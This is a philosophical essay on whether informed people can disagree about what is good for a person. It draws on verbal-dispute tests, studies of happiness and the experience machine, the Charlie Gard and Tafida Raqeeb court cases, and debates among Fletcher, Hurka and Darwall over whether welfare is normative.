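Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, suggests a test. He begins with William James's story of a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel moves round the trunk, always keeping the trunk between them. Whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "going round" means. He does if it means passing to the squirrel's north, east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then to one side, then behind it. Once people distinguish the two senses, they have nothing left to argue about.

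Chalmers calls a dispute verbal if it arises wholly because the two sides disagree about what a word means. To test for this, we ban the word and see whether they can still state some part of their disagreement. If they can, and that part isn't itself verbal, the original dispute wasn't wholly about the word.

Suppose a student is learning Greek, which develops her capacities but is unpleasant for her. A hedonist says that she would be better off giving it up, and a perfectionist says that she would be worse off. We now ban "better off", "well-being", "good for" and "benefit", and introduce two new terms: "well-being₁" for the balance of pleasure over pain, and "well-being₂" for the development of human capacities. The hedonist and the perfectionist agree that giving up Greek would increase the student's well-being₁ and reduce her well-being₂. If they have nothing left to disagree about,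 their dispute was only about words, like the one about the squirrel.

The hedonist and the perfectionist can probably still state their disagreement without the banned words. The student's father loves her and wonders what to hope for on her behalf. The hedonist thinks he should hope that she gives up Greek, and the perfectionist thinks he should hope that she keeps going. A different hedonist might agree with the perfectionist that the father should hope, for his daughter's own sake, that she perseveres. If this hedonist also agreed with the perfectionist about everything else of this kind, we would suspect that he was just using "well-being" as a name for pleasure. Chalmers accepts that a dispute over the same sentence can be verbal between one pair of people and substantive between another.

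Someone might object that "hope for her own sake" is just another way of talking about what is good for her. We could ban that phrase too, and then "should", but eventually the two sides would have no words left to state their disagreement. Chalmers doesn't think this always shows that a dispute is verbal. When a Kantian and a consequentialist disagree about which acts are right, they can't state their disagreement without moral words, but the disagreement still seems substantive. He thinks they have reached bedrock, a concept so basic that nobody can clarify the dispute in more basic terms.

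If Darwall is right that a person's good is what one should want for her insofar as one cares for her, then "good for" isn't bedrock, although "should" may be. If no such analysis works, "good for" may be bedrock, but Chalmers warns that few words are bedrock. Two people who agree on everything else about a vehicle and disagree only about whether it is a car are disagreeing about the word "car". The student's case seems different because her father still has to decide what to hope for, even if he never uses the word "good".

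The test also affects the argument about film noir, because the two viewers' dispute may be only verbal. Someone defending Darwall could revise his second premise to say that if the concept of a person's good were non-normative, people who agreed on all the other non-normative facts could have only a verbal dispute about it. Film noir would then not be a counterexample, but another of Chalmers's examples might be. Two people could agree about how a mouse behaves and how its brain works and still disagree about whether it is conscious. Chalmers thinks this dispute may be bedrock too, and "conscious" doesn't seem to be a normative word. If so, a disagreement can be more than verbal, and persist despite agreement on everything else, without being about what anyone should do or want.

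### Arguing about how to use a word

Two people can mean different things by a word and still have a substantive dispute. Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, describe two cooks, Oscar and Callie, who taste the same chili. Oscar says it is spicy, and Callie says it isn't. They agree about how it tastes, and there may be no settled fact about how hot a dish must be to count as "spicy" in their kitchen. If each uses a different threshold, both are saying something true. But they still disagree about which threshold to use, and the choice matters because cooks tend to stop adding spice to a dish once everyone calls it spicy.

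Plunkett and Sundell call this a metalinguistic negotiation. By using a word in competing ways, the speakers argue, usually without saying so, about how to use it. Plunkett and Sundell argue that disagreement doesn't show that people mean the same thing by their words, so they would resist using the two communities' disagreement to show that "good for" has a shared meaning.

A hedonist and a perfectionist could be negotiating in this way. Suppose they govern a school that has promised to promote its pupils' well-being, and they are deciding whether to keep Greek compulsory. The hedonist uses "well-being" for pleasure, and the perfectionist uses it for the development of capacities. Both may be right, in their own senses, about how Greek affects the pupils' "well-being". But they still have to decide which sense the school should adopt, and whether the pupils must study Greek depends on their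 answer. Chalmers also recognises that disputes about words can matter, for example when people argue about what counts as torture.

A contextualist could use this idea to answer Fletcher, suggesting that Masha's friend says "no" to the passer-by because she is proposing a different standard, even though what he said was true by his. But the passer-by responds by explaining that he was talking about Masha's physical condition, rather than defending his standard as Callie does when she keeps insisting that the chili isn't spicy. So the conversation about Masha doesn't look much like a negotiation, though the one between the governors might.

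In *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, Marques argues that metalinguistic negotiations are neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine evaluative dispute. The examples here give some support to both claims. The novelist's friends could disagree without discussing any word, if one was glad about his pleasant illusion and the other was sorry. And two governors could argue about the word "well-being" merely because a grant was available for projects with that label.

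If someone asks the hedonist governor why the school should use "well-being" for pleasure, he is likely to say that pleasure is what is worth wanting for the pupils for their own sake, and the perfectionist will deny this. Their argument about the word then depends on a disagreement they could have had without using the word.

### How a measure can hide the disagreement

Governments and researchers who study well-being have to choose something to measure, even though hedonists and perfectionists disagree about what well-being is. This choice can make an evaluative disagreement look like a factual one.

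Suppose researchers study thousands of people in jobs like Lena's two posts and find the same pattern, that people enjoy themselves more in jobs like A and achieve more aims in jobs like B. The researchers can report that jobs like A are better for well-being if they define it as average enjoyment, or that jobs like B are better if they define it as the number of aims people achieve. Both reports would be correctly calculated from the same data. Lena's two friends could accept every number in them and still disagree about which report had measured well-being.

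Alexandrova calls hypotheses of this kind mixed claims. They are empirical, because researchers test them by collecting data, but at least one of their terms presupposes a value judgement. "Jobs like A increase well-being" is a mixed claim because defining "well-being" requires a view about what is good for people, whereas "people in jobs like A report more enjoyment" doesn't require such a view. In *Well-being and philosophy of science*, she argues that the science of well-being is best seen as a mixed science, rather than a natural or a social one.

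Alexandrova became interested in the subject through a debate between psychologists. Some favoured measuring how people feel from moment to moment, and others favoured asking people how satisfied they are with their lives. The two approaches gave different results for how painful colonoscopies are overall. Suppose one procedure lasts ten minutes at a pain level of 6, and another adds five minutes at a level of 2. Adding up the pain minute by minute gives 60 for the first and 70 for the second, so the second is worse. A patient looking back might still rate the second as milder because it ended gently. Alexandrova concluded that the psychologists were studying different things rather than disagreeing about measurement, and that the real question was how each was related to well-being.

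According to *Well-Being Contextualism and Capabilities*, some philosophers think that at most one theory of well-being is true and that only measures of what it describes are valid. Alexandrova objects that philosophers have no single theory to offer. She adds that even someone who had chosen hedonism, say, couldn't deduce from it whether a particular quality-of-life questionnaire for people with diabetes was good. She recommends developing more specific theories for particular groups and purposes.

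This may give researchers better questionnaires, but it doesn't remove the need to choose between them. In an interview quoted in *Philosophy of Well-Being*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, Alexandrova says it would be a shame if development economists and developmental psychologists defined well-being in the same way. A reader asked what to do if one had to choose between promoting well-being as the economists define it and as the psychologists do. An official with money for only one children's programme could face this choice. Even if she knew exactly how every child would score on both measures, she would still have to decide which score mattered more for the children.

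## Do well-informed people in fact disagree about someone's good?

Nobody has directly observed residual disagreement, because it is an idealisation in which people share all the facts. But researchers can give many people the same description of someone and compare their judgements. Similarly, parents and doctors in court cases may study the same medical file and reach opposite conclusions about what is best for a child. These people share far fewer facts. Their answers may differ because they disagree about what is good for the person, but also because they read carelessly, imagined facts that the description leaves out, or understood the question differently.

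### Contented villains

Psychologists usually count a person as happy if she often feels good, rarely feels bad and is satisfied with her life. In *True Happiness*, Phillips, De Freitas and colleagues (2017) tested whether people ordinarily use "happy" this way or also consider how morally good the person's life is. In their first study, 593 people, including 129 with expertise in happiness research, read about a janitor, a nurse or an uncle. The researchers used the same words to describe every character as feeling good, rarely feeling bad and being highly satisfied with life. Some characters lived morally good lives, for instance by caring for sick children, and others did terrible things, such as killing children.

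Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the character was happy. Among those who read about only one character, the average rating was 6.34 for good characters and 5.44 for bad ones. Other participants read both a good and a bad version of the same character, so they could see that only the morality differed, and their averages were 6.48 and 5.63. The experts showed the same pattern as everyone else.

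Participants might have been reluctant to say anything nice about bad people. To test this, the researchers showed 125 people a short lecture. Half of them heard that happiness goes with selfishness, discrimination and poor health. These participants thought less of happiness afterwards, but the character's morality still affected their ratings about as much as the other half's. In another study, 201 people read about either a shallow liar who used others to get ahead or a violent white supremacist. They rated the white supremacist as happier (5.74 versus 5.23), the opposite of what we would expect from dislike alone.

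The last study, with 400 participants, compared moral differences with differences in wealth, work and surroundings. Some participants learned how the characters felt, and others had to guess. The table gives the average happiness ratings.

| Difference between the lives | Participants know the characters feel good | Better life | Worse life | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | No | 4.65 | 2.20 | 2.45 |
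| Moral | Yes | 6.29 | 4.93 | 1.36 |
| Non-moral | No | 5.76 | 2.57 | 3.19 |
| Non-moral | Yes | 6.49 | 6.20 | 0.29 |

When participants had to guess how people felt, they judged poor people with terrible jobs much less happy than rich people with comfortable ones. Almost all of this gap disappeared once participants knew that both felt good. The gap between moral and immoral people also shrank but remained large. Phillips and colleagues conclude that people treat a person's morality as directly relevant to whether she is happy, and not only as a clue to how she feels.

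The spread of the ratings is more relevant than these averages, which compare judgements about different characters, because residual disagreement is between people judging the same one. When participants knew that the characters felt good, the standard deviation, which measures how far ratings typically fall from the average, was 0.62 for the morally good characters and 1.94 for the bad ones. So people who had read the same description of a contented wrongdoer disagreed considerably about whether that person was happy. Part of the difference in spread comes from the scale, because the good characters' average rating was 6.29 out of 7, which left little room for higher ratings.

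The participants may also have disagreed about how the wrongdoers felt. Of the 279 people who read both versions in the first study, the researchers excluded 95 for wrongly answering at least one question about the characters' feelings. Some of them had probably read carelessly, but others may have refused to believe that someone who kills children rarely feels bad. When participants explained their ratings, they cited differences in how the characters felt in about 48 per cent of the explanations, although the descriptions ruled these out. In only about 22 per cent did they say that morality was directly relevant to happiness.

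In a separate study of 203 people, Phillips and colleagues asked some participants whether the character "feels good" instead of "is happy". The average rating was 6.60 for good characters and 6.57 for bad ones, so these participants seem to have accepted that the bad characters felt good. But someone can feel good and still lack peace of mind. According to later research described by the Cognitive Science Society, Americans think happiness requires inner harmony, and they will call a bad person happy if they believe that person is at peace. If this is right, two people who disagree about the contented killer may be imagining different states of mind.

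Even if participants imagine the same mind, they could think the killer is happy and still think his life is a disaster for him. The experiments therefore give only indirect evidence about well-being. They do show that a moral difference can change whether people call someone "happy", a word psychologists use purely descriptively, and that participants don't necessarily believe the facts they are given.

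### Choosing a machine and judging a life

Most people say they would not plug into Nozick's experience machine, however pleasant the experiences it offered. Philosophers have often taken this as evidence against hedonism. If those philosophers are right, the minority who would plug in seem to disagree with the majority about what is good for them.

The philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed Nozick's experience machine case. In his version, as The Chronicle of Higher Education retold it, a man comes to your door, tells you that your brain has been in an experience machine all along, and offers to unplug you. If people refuse Nozick's machine because they value reality, they should ask to leave this one. Many didn't, and reality became less attractive when De Brigard added that life outside was nothing like the life they knew. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) still attributes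 much of people's reluctance to plug in to risk aversion and status quo bias, a preference for things to stay as they are.

Dan Weijers measured how much the wording matters by changing Nozick's experience machine scenario in stages. Removing irrelevant features, such as reasons to doubt the machine, shifted answers by 16 percentage points. Answers shifted by another 12 points when participants chose for a stranger instead of themselves, and by 12 more when the stranger had no familiar life to give up. After the full 40-point shift, the overwhelming preference for reality was gone. In *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, Weijers argues that status quo bias best explains why people stay in reality, but the change aimed at that bias accounts for only 12 of the 40 points.

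Apparent status quo bias may also be something more reasonable. Leaving a life usually means leaving the people in it, and someone who refuses may care more about her friends than about keeping things as they are. The machine itself could also put people off, so *Nozick's experience machine* (Hindriks and Douven, 2018) included scenarios that offered a less invasive "experience pill".

A more basic difficulty with using these surveys as evidence of disagreement about a person's good is that people may refuse the machine for other reasons. A mother might think the machine would be better for her and still refuse it because her children need her. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* lists moral concerns like hers as one way people fail to imagine the case as Nozick intended. Some people who turn down the machine for themselves would advise a stranger to enter it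 permanently. They may be inconsistent, or they may think the stranger has no obligations they need to worry about.

Eden Lin's version avoids most of these problems. *Freebie Problem* (Weijers and Nicholls 2018) presents it as a comparison between A and B, whose lives feel exactly the same from the inside, but B's takes place in an experience machine and nobody cares about him or depends on him. The question is whether A's life is higher in welfare. Participants don't have to choose a life, so the effort and risk of changing one don't matter. A hedonist has to say that the lives are equally good, while someone who thinks that being loved benefits a person, over and above the feeling of being loved, will say that A's is better. If two people understood the question, accepted the description and still gave different answers, it would be hard to explain their disagreement by a difference in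 what they expected to happen.

Defenders of the original thought experiment also reply that philosophers are better than the public at keeping to the details of an imaginary case. They may be right, but philosophers also disagree with each other. Most have thought about the machine for longer than any member of the public who was surveyed, and in the PhilPapers survey they were still split between objective list, desire satisfaction and hedonist theories of well-being.

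### Living with a disability and imagining it

Many outsiders think life with a serious disability must be bad, but many people who live such lives say otherwise. Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) interviewed 153 people with disabilities for *The disability paradox*. Of those whose disabilities were moderate to serious, 54.3 per cent described their quality of life as good or excellent.

Much of this disagreement is about facts. Research collected by the sociologist Ruut Veenhoven, as described by Erasmus University Rotterdam, includes an American study of people who had become paraplegic twenty years earlier and were living at home. Their average happiness was only half a point below that of other Americans, and Veenhoven attributes most of the loss to the effects of disability on work, income and marriage. People who imagine becoming paralysed or blind tend to say that their lives would be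 over, because they think mainly about what they could no longer do. They are predicting how they would feel, and their predictions are usually too gloomy.

Suppose an outsider learns all this and still thinks that a paraplegic man who calls his life excellent is doing badly. She might say that he is in denial. If she means that he is secretly miserable, she is making another factual claim, which his friends or his diary might refute. If she accepts that he is as cheerful as he says but thinks he has no reason to be, their dispute is evaluative. He may also mean "excellent for someone in my position".

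Even after clearing up these points, two people could still disagree about him. One might think that he has lost nothing that matters to his well-being, since he enjoys his life as much as before. The other might think that he has lost something that was good for him, walking in the hills, and that his contentment is a separate good that doesn't cancel the loss. But the disability paradox contrasts the reports of people who know their own lives with the impressions of people who mostly don't, so it is not itself evidence that people disagree in this way.

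### What was in dispute over Charlie Gard

Charlie Gard had a rare inherited disease that deprived his cells of energy. By April 2017, when he was eight months old, he was deaf, had severe epilepsy, and could not breathe or move his arms and legs unaided. Great Ormond Street Hospital in London asked the High Court for permission to withdraw his ventilator. His parents, Connie Yates and Chris Gard, wanted to take him to the United States for nucleoside therapy, which nobody had tried on people or mice with his form of the disease.

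The High Court's judgment in *Great Ormond Street Hospital v Yates & Ors* (2017) records several disagreements about the facts. Charlie's doctors thought his brain damage was severe and irreversible, and one of them said Charlie no longer had a sleep-wake cycle. His mother said she could tell when he was asleep, and that he had been on a sedative when the doctors last recorded his brain activity. She also thought he enjoyed being tickled. A nurse who had spent more than 200 hours in his bed space said it was impossible to know whether he felt pain, pleasure or comfort, while the hospital's main expert, Professor A, thought he probably felt pain.

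They disagreed about his prospects too. The American neurologist who had offered the therapy said it was unlikely to benefit Charlie's brain, but that the probability was not zero. The judge, Mr Justice Francis, put the chance of any benefit "as close to zero as makes no difference". He called the therapy futile, meaning pointless or of no effective benefit.

Charlie's parents and doctors agreed on the question that seems most obviously evaluative. They all thought his present life was not good enough to be worth sustaining. "We would not fight for the quality of life he has now," his mother said. His father told the court that they would let Charlie go if the therapy produced no improvement after three months.

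Professor A said that she and the American neurologist did not really differ on the science. Their remaining disagreement was evaluative, over how much suffering a small chance of improvement could justify. He would have treated Charlie if the boy's parents wanted it and could pay, but she thought Charlie's suffering outweighed any theoretical chance of success. She attributed their disagreement to a "cultural difference in philosophy" between their countries.

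A calculation separates the medical part of this judgement from the rest. Let *p* be the chance that the therapy works, *B* how good the improvement would be for Charlie, and *C* how bad three more months of treatment would be for him. On a simple weighing, the attempt is in his interests if *p* × *B* is greater than *C*. Suppose two people agree that *p* is 1 in 1,000. If one thinks *B* is 2,000 times *C*, the expected benefit is twice the harm. If the other thinks *B* is 500 times *C*, it is half the harm. Doctors can estimate *p* and describe what Charlie would feel and be able to do if the therapy worked, but no scan can measure how good that would be for him compared with how bad three months of suffering would be. If *p* is zero, however, the ratio of *B* to *C* makes no difference, and the judge found that *p* was almost zero.

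The word "futile" can hide this distinction because it sounds like a medical finding. A treatment can benefit a patient without affecting the underlying disease, as a passage in the European Court of Human Rights (2017) decision on Charlie's case acknowledges. Whether a treatment is futile in the judge's sense therefore depends partly on what counts as a benefit. According to the same passage, the distinction made no difference in Charlie's case because the judge had found the potential benefit was zero.

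In July, new scans showed that Charlie had no muscle left in some parts of his body. His parents then accepted that he was beyond help, and the High Court's second judgment, *GOSH v Gard* (2017), records a consensus between them, his doctors and the American neurologist. This suggests that they had disagreed about what to do mostly because they disagreed about his prospects. Even after the scans, they disagreed about some of the facts. Great Ormond Street Hospital told the court on the day of the judgment that his parents still believed his brain had been undamaged in January and that treatment could have worked then.

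Earlier that month, Great Ormond Street Hospital's barrister had described another disagreement as "more fundamental" (*GOSH's Position Statement*, 2017). Charlie's parents thought that they alone had the right to decide about his treatment, while the hospital thought that a court should decide when parents and doctors could not agree. Two people could disagree about this while agreeing about what was good for Charlie.

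### Agreement on the prognosis

In 2019 the High Court heard a case in which the medical facts were less controversial. Tafida Raqeeb, who was five, had severe and irreversible brain damage after a malformed blood vessel burst. According to Field Court Chambers' *Raqeeb v Barts Health NHS Trust* (2019), the doctors agreed that she was minimally aware, if at all, that she did not appear to be in pain, and that treatment would keep her more or less as she was, perhaps for a long time. Her doctors wanted to withdraw treatment, but her parents wanted to continue it. The judge ruled that it should continue (Quarterly Medical Law Review, 2019).

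Tafida's case comes closer to residual disagreement than Charlie's, because nobody was relying on an untested cure. But "minimally aware, if at all" leaves open whether she experienced anything, and her parents may have been more hopeful about this than her doctors were. "Best interests" is also a legal test, which judges apply with a strong presumption in favour of prolonging life. A doctor and a parent could agree that continued life would do a child neither good nor harm, but disagree about whether to preserve it. *Raqeeb, Haastrup and Evans*, an article comparing Tafida's case with two others, warns that courts using this test may reach inconsistent conclusions.

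In *Worth living or worth dying?* (2019), Brick, Kahane and colleagues removed some of these uncertainties by giving 130 people in the UK the same six descriptions of severely ill infants. They based four of the infants on real cases, including Charlie's. They told participants what each infant could feel and do, and that there was no hope of improvement. They asked participants to ignore the cost of treatment and its effects on the family, and to say whether life had any benefit for the infant.

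Brick and colleagues described an infant modelled on Charlie, with possible awareness, possible suffering and no pleasure, and ruled out the improvement that Charlie's parents were hoping for. 81 per cent agreed that life had no benefit for this infant, a judgement that Charlie's parents and doctors had also shared. Only 12 per cent said the same of an infant with low suffering, moderate pleasures and some capacity for relationships.

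Participants were more divided about treatment in some of the other cases. One infant had normal cognition, moderate pleasure and moderate suffering, but was paralysed and unable to communicate. Forty-one per cent of participants thought doctors were obliged to continue treatment, 16 per cent thought they were obliged to withdraw it, and 43 per cent thought either was permissible. Participants may have imagined different amounts of suffering, since "moderate" could mean an occasional ache to one and hours of distress every day to another. Their disagreement therefore may not show that they weighed pleasure against suffering differently, as Lena's two friends weigh her enjoyment against her aims.

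Participants' judgements about the infants' good also didn't fully determine their answers about treatment. Across all six cases, when participants said that life had no benefit for the infant, they called withdrawal obligatory in only 65 per cent of answers and called either course permissible in 33 per cent. Someone who thinks that life is doing a child no good may still want to leave the decision to the parents. Answers about benefit are therefore better evidence of disagreement about well-being than answers to the treatment question, which is closer to the one a court has to answer.

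### What a decisive study would need

Researchers could get better evidence by asking directly about a person's good. They might ask participants which of Lena's two posts would be better for her in itself, leaving aside its effects on other people and what she ought to do, and then ask what someone who cared about her should hope happens, for her sake. If two participants disagreed on the first question but agreed on the second, their dispute might only be about what "better for" means.

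Researchers would also need to follow individual participants. Suppose two people both think that post A is better for Lena, but each ticks the wrong box one time in ten. Their answers will differ in 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18 per cent of cases, even though they never disagree. Researchers could ask the same question again a few weeks later and in a different form, and count only the differences that persisted. They could also let participants argue with each other, in case one had overlooked something the other could point out.

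Getting participants to agree on the facts is harder. Researchers would have to give them a description, ask what else they were assuming, correct any assumptions that contradict the description, and supply details where participants had imagined different things. They should keep people who refuse to believe the description in the study and find out why, because excluding them could hide a factual disagreement or make opinion look more uniform than it is.

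No description could include every fact about Lena, but participants could ask for the facts that mattered to them. If two participants received and believed everything either had asked for, and still ranked the posts differently, ignorance of those facts could not explain their disagreement. A fact that neither had thought of might still change one of their minds. Using an invented person makes this kind of study easier because the researchers can answer any question about her, which they could not do for a real person. However, participants have to take those answers on trust, whereas they could check some of the answers about a real person themselves.

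## Is a judgement about someone's good a normative judgement?

Suppose a study like this found two people who had received every fact they asked for and still disagreed about which post would be better for Lena. What they disagree about depends on what kind of judgement "post B would be better for her" is. A normative judgement bears directly on what to do, want or feel, so a person who accepts it and gives it no weight is irrational. "Post B has a longer commute" isn't normative, because Lena could accept it and not care without being irrational.

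If "better for Lena" is purely descriptive, then which post is better for her is one more non-evaluative fact about her, like the length of her commute. Two people who agreed on all such facts would agree on that one too. They could still dispute how much her well-being matters, for example when it conflicts with a promise she has made, but not what it consists in. If the judgement is normative, it is not among the facts they agreed on, and they can still disagree about her well-being itself.

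### Fletcher's comparison with morality

Fletcher argues that judgements about a person's good are normative because they resemble moral judgements, which most philosophers count as normative if anything is. He doesn't start from a definition of "normative", because many definitions presuppose a metaethical theory his opponents may reject. He also doesn't count a judgement as normative just because it implies that someone has a reason to act. "That's a snake" implies a reason to step back, but it is an ordinary description of an animal.

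Instead he looks for the features that make philosophers call moral judgements normative, and asks whether judgements about well-being share them. One such feature is prescriptive language. We say that a job would be "good" or "bad" for Lena, or that she "needs" friends, much as we use "good", "bad" and "must" in moral talk. This is weak evidence by itself, because we also call toasters "good".

Authority in deliberation is more important. When people accept that an act would be morally wrong, they usually take that to settle whether to do it. Fletcher thinks a person's own good has similar authority when no moral considerations are in play. He imagines a choice between two outcomes for two strangers, Vikram and Julia. In one, Vikram gets 500 units of well-being and Julia gets 1, and in the other the numbers are reversed. An outsider might reasonably flip a coin. But if Julia is the one choosing,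 it would be strange to tell her that she must flip a coin too. Her own well-being seems to give her a reason to choose the outcome in which she does better, if only to break the tie.

Judgements about well-being are also connected with feeling and motivation. We expect someone who thinks an option would be best for her to prefer it, and we think something has gone wrong if she doesn't. This holds even when she can't affect the outcome. In Fletcher's example, Ursula learns at the airport that she might get a free upgrade. She can't improve her chances, but she has a reason to hope for the upgrade because she would be better off with it.

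The remaining feature in Fletcher's original argument is fundamental disagreement. He accepts that this is not enough on its own, given Olson's objection about judgements of genre. Ridge reports that Fletcher's 2021 book, *Dear Prudence*, adds a fifth feature, our reluctance to defer wholly to other people. A runner might rely on her doctor about whether marathons will damage her knees, but it would be odd for her to let the doctor decide whether healthy knees matter more to her life than athletic achievement.

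Fletcher thinks that no non-normative way of talking has all of these features. Etiquette, for instance, has many "musts", but people can know its rules without caring about them. It is also hard to imagine two societies disagreeing about etiquette as radically as people disagree about morality.

He also argues that the truth of a desire theory wouldn't show that judgements about someone's good are non-normative. On such a theory, things are good for Lena because they fulfil her desires. That they fulfil her desires is a non-normative fact, but the judgement "this is good for Lena" could still be normative. Similarly, a utilitarian might think that an act is wrong because it fails to maximise pleasure. How much pleasure an act produces is also a non-normative fact, but nobody concludes that "wrong" is a non-normative word.

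### Benefits, beauty and promises

Fletcher quotes two philosophers on the other side, who doubt that welfare is normative. Bart Streumer compares benefit and harm with beauty. A painting's beauty may give people a reason to see it and may make it wrong to destroy it, but Streumer thinks beauty isn't itself a normative property. Similarly, the fact that something benefits Lena might give people reasons without being a normative fact. Olson asks why we should add welfare to the many normative concepts we already have if we can do without it.

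Ridge makes a similar argument using promises. Most people move straight from "I promised" to "I ought to do it" because they also believe that people should keep their promises, so the move doesn't show that "promise" is a normative word. A person who thought that nobody ever had a reason to do anything could still tell a promise from a prediction. Similarly, most people believe that they have reason to look after their own well-being. That belief would explain why judgements about well-being carry authority and arouse feelings, even if the judgements were purely descriptive.

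This weakens two of Fletcher's marks, but a purely descriptive view still has to explain the disagreement. If "good for Lena" meant "fulfils her desires", a hedonist who denied that achieving her aims benefited her would be misusing the words, and if it meant "pleasant for her", the desire theorist would be. Any such definition turns at least one familiar theory of well-being into a verbal mistake. Someone who favours the descriptive view could reply that "good for" is vague and that each theorist has made it precise in a different way. But then the theorists should have nothing left to dispute once they had distinguished their meanings, and the father wondering whether to hope that his daughter gives up Greek would still have no answer.

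### Hurka's case against "good for"

Many philosophers treat "good for" as a distinct evaluative concept, which neither describes natural facts nor reduces to what Hurka (2020) calls "simply good", meaning good without being good *for* anyone in particular. In *Against ‘Good For’/‘Well-Being’, for ‘Simply Good’*, Hurka argues that no useful concept of this kind exists.

He accepts that "good for" has many legitimate uses. Some are descriptive. "The tax cut was good for the rich" may mean only that it gave them money, and even someone who wishes they hadn't received it can agree. In other uses, "good for Lena" might mean that something is simply good, is part of her life, and is good because she enjoys it or wants it. This is an evaluation, but the only evaluative concept it needs is "simply good".

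Hurka compares two arguments for the same conclusion to test whether we need the concept of "good for" as well as "simply good". A utilitarian might argue that we should promote what is simply good, that only what is good for individuals is simply good, and that only pleasure is good for individuals. It follows that we should promote only pleasure. But the utilitarian could instead say that we should promote what is simply good and that only pleasure is simply good. The shorter argument leads to the same actions, so "good for" seems to add nothing.

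Defenders of "good for" usually reply that the "for" marks a relation to a person. Hurka distinguishes two things this could mean. The first is that a relation to the person *makes* the thing good, as when mathematics is good for a boy because he enjoys it. But someone could equally say that the boy's enjoyment of mathematics is simply good, rather than good for him. The second is that the value itself is relative to the boy, in addition to whatever makes the thing valuable. Hurka finds this idea mysterious and doesn't think anyone has explained what it adds.

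Hurka also thinks that those who want to use only "good for" will find they can't. Suppose we can save either a person or a plant, and each would develop 80 per cent of its capacities. Richard Kraut, who rejects simple goodness, thinks we should save the person because her flourishing is better for her than the plant's is for it. Hurka asks how Kraut can make this comparison, given that both would flourish to the same degree. The comparison seems to rely on the thought that human capacities are better than a plant's, without being better *for* anyone.

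If Hurka is right, Lena's friends could still disagree, but their dispute would be about which post would put more simple goodness into her life. His argument has more trouble with people we think deserve to suffer. Suppose the novelist is an unrepentant torturer, and two people who know him agree that his enjoying his retirement is simply bad. They could still disagree about whether his pleasant false belief is good for him. They agree on all the descriptive facts, and neither thinks his pleasure is simply good, so neither of Hurka's readings captures their disagreement. Hurka could say they disagree about whether the pleasure *would* be simply good if the man deserved no punishment. This is possible, but it is a roundabout way to put a question that "good for him" expresses directly.

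In *Good‐For and Good‐Simpliciter*, Abma surveys arguments that one of these two concepts is incoherent or superfluous and concludes that the arguments are not yet decisive.

### The rational care theory

Darwall agrees with Fletcher that welfare is a normative concept but disagrees about how it is normative. He rejects the assumption, which many philosophers make, that if something is good for me, it follows that *I* have a reason to want it. He describes a depressed man who would rather stay at home and sleep, although he knows he would enjoy an evening with friends more and get more from it. The man accepts that going out would be better for him but doesn't see why that matters, because he doesn't think he is worth caring about. Someone who loathes himself might even treat an activity's benefit to him as a reason to avoid it.

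Most of us would say that both men are wrong about their reasons. But neither seems to contradict himself, as he would if "good for me" meant "something I have reason to want". Darwall concludes that the normativity of welfare must lie instead in its connection with care. According to his rational care theory, to be good for a person is to be something one should want for him for his sake, insofar as one cares for him.

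Darwall compares this with the connection between ends and means. If a woman intends to catch the 8.15 train and can do so only by leaving at 8, she is inconsistent if she neither leaves at 8 nor gives up the plan. It doesn't follow that she ought to leave at 8, because the plan might be a bad one. Similarly, a friend who cares for the depressed man and thinks an evening out would be good for him is inconsistent if this makes no difference to what she wants for him. By caring, she treats him as worth caring for. He denies that he is, so he can accept that the evening would be good for him and still see no reason to go.

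The theory doesn't specify what we should want for people we care about. A hedonist can say that we should want them to have pleasure, and a perfectionist can say that we should want them to develop their capacities. The novelist's two friends could therefore both accept the theory.

### Does caring already mean wanting someone's good?

The most common objection to the theory is that it is circular. It explains a person's good in terms of caring for her, but caring for her seems to consist at least partly in wanting what is good for her. Hurka makes this objection and cites Rosati's *Darwall on Welfare and Rational Care* (2006). Ridge lists Fred Feldman among others who discuss it. If the objection is right, then on this theory what is good for Lena is what we should want for her in so far as we want what is good for her. This is true, but it wouldn't help anyone who didn't already know what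 "good for" meant.

In his book, Darwall replies that he doesn't need to define care. He thinks it is a natural psychological kind, a state that psychologists can identify and study, just as chemists could study gold before they knew its atomic structure. He also points out that there is more to care than wanting someone's good. A person could come to want a stranger to prosper through association of ideas, as Mill thought people come to want money for itself, or perhaps on a whim. If the stranger then fell ill, this person would be frustrated, but someone who cared would be sad for the stranger. We explain why people want someone's good by saying that they care for him, and Darwall thinks we never explain why they care for him by saying that they want his good.

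These points show that caring for someone is different from wanting their good, but wanting their good could still be part of caring. Darwall later accepted that it is, writing in *Reply to Feldman, Hurka, and Rosati* (2006), as quoted by Brown, that "the very idea of caring for someone involves desiring that person's good". Some philosophers would accept the resulting circularity, on the grounds that an analysis can be informative without reducing one concept to others. Brown can't, because he combines the theory with expressivism and so has to describe attitudes like care without using evaluative concepts.

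Brown tries to remove the circle in two steps. First, he uses the theory itself to replace "wanting Lena's good" with "wanting whatever it is rational to want for Lena in so far as one cares for her". This still mentions care, so he then replaces "care" with a list of the attitudes that make it up, such as joy at her successes, fear when she seems to be in danger, and grief at losing her. The desire for her good is one of these attitudes. On his account, a person has this desire if they have a desire that is connected in the right way to their beliefs about what it is rational to want for someone towards whom one has all these attitudes. For example, if they believe that people with these attitudes should want Lena to enjoy herself, the desire will lead them to help her do so.

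Some circularity remains, because the desire belongs to the set of attitudes that Brown uses to describe it. He considers this harmless. A state can get its identity partly from its place in a network of other states, as a bishop in chess gets its identity partly from rules that also mention the other pieces.

Even if the circle is harmless, Brown's formula may not distinguish caring from hating. Someone who hates Lena also has a network of attitudes towards her, including joy when things seem to go badly for her and disappointment when they seem to go well. We could say he wants whatever it is rational to want for someone towards whom one has those attitudes. If each attitude is described only by its place in the network, the two networks have the same shape, and we need something outside them to distinguish caring from hating.

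Brown's account of how children learn to care may show how we can identify care without first saying what is good for people. From their second year, children respond to other people's distress, and they don't need a concept of well-being to do so. Later they respond to a person's situation as a whole, and can ask which features of it they ought to respond to. If care grows out of being moved to comfort someone in distress, we can identify it by that origin, which hatred doesn't share. This is close to Darwall's original reply that care is a natural psychological state, and it seems to be the most important part of the defence.

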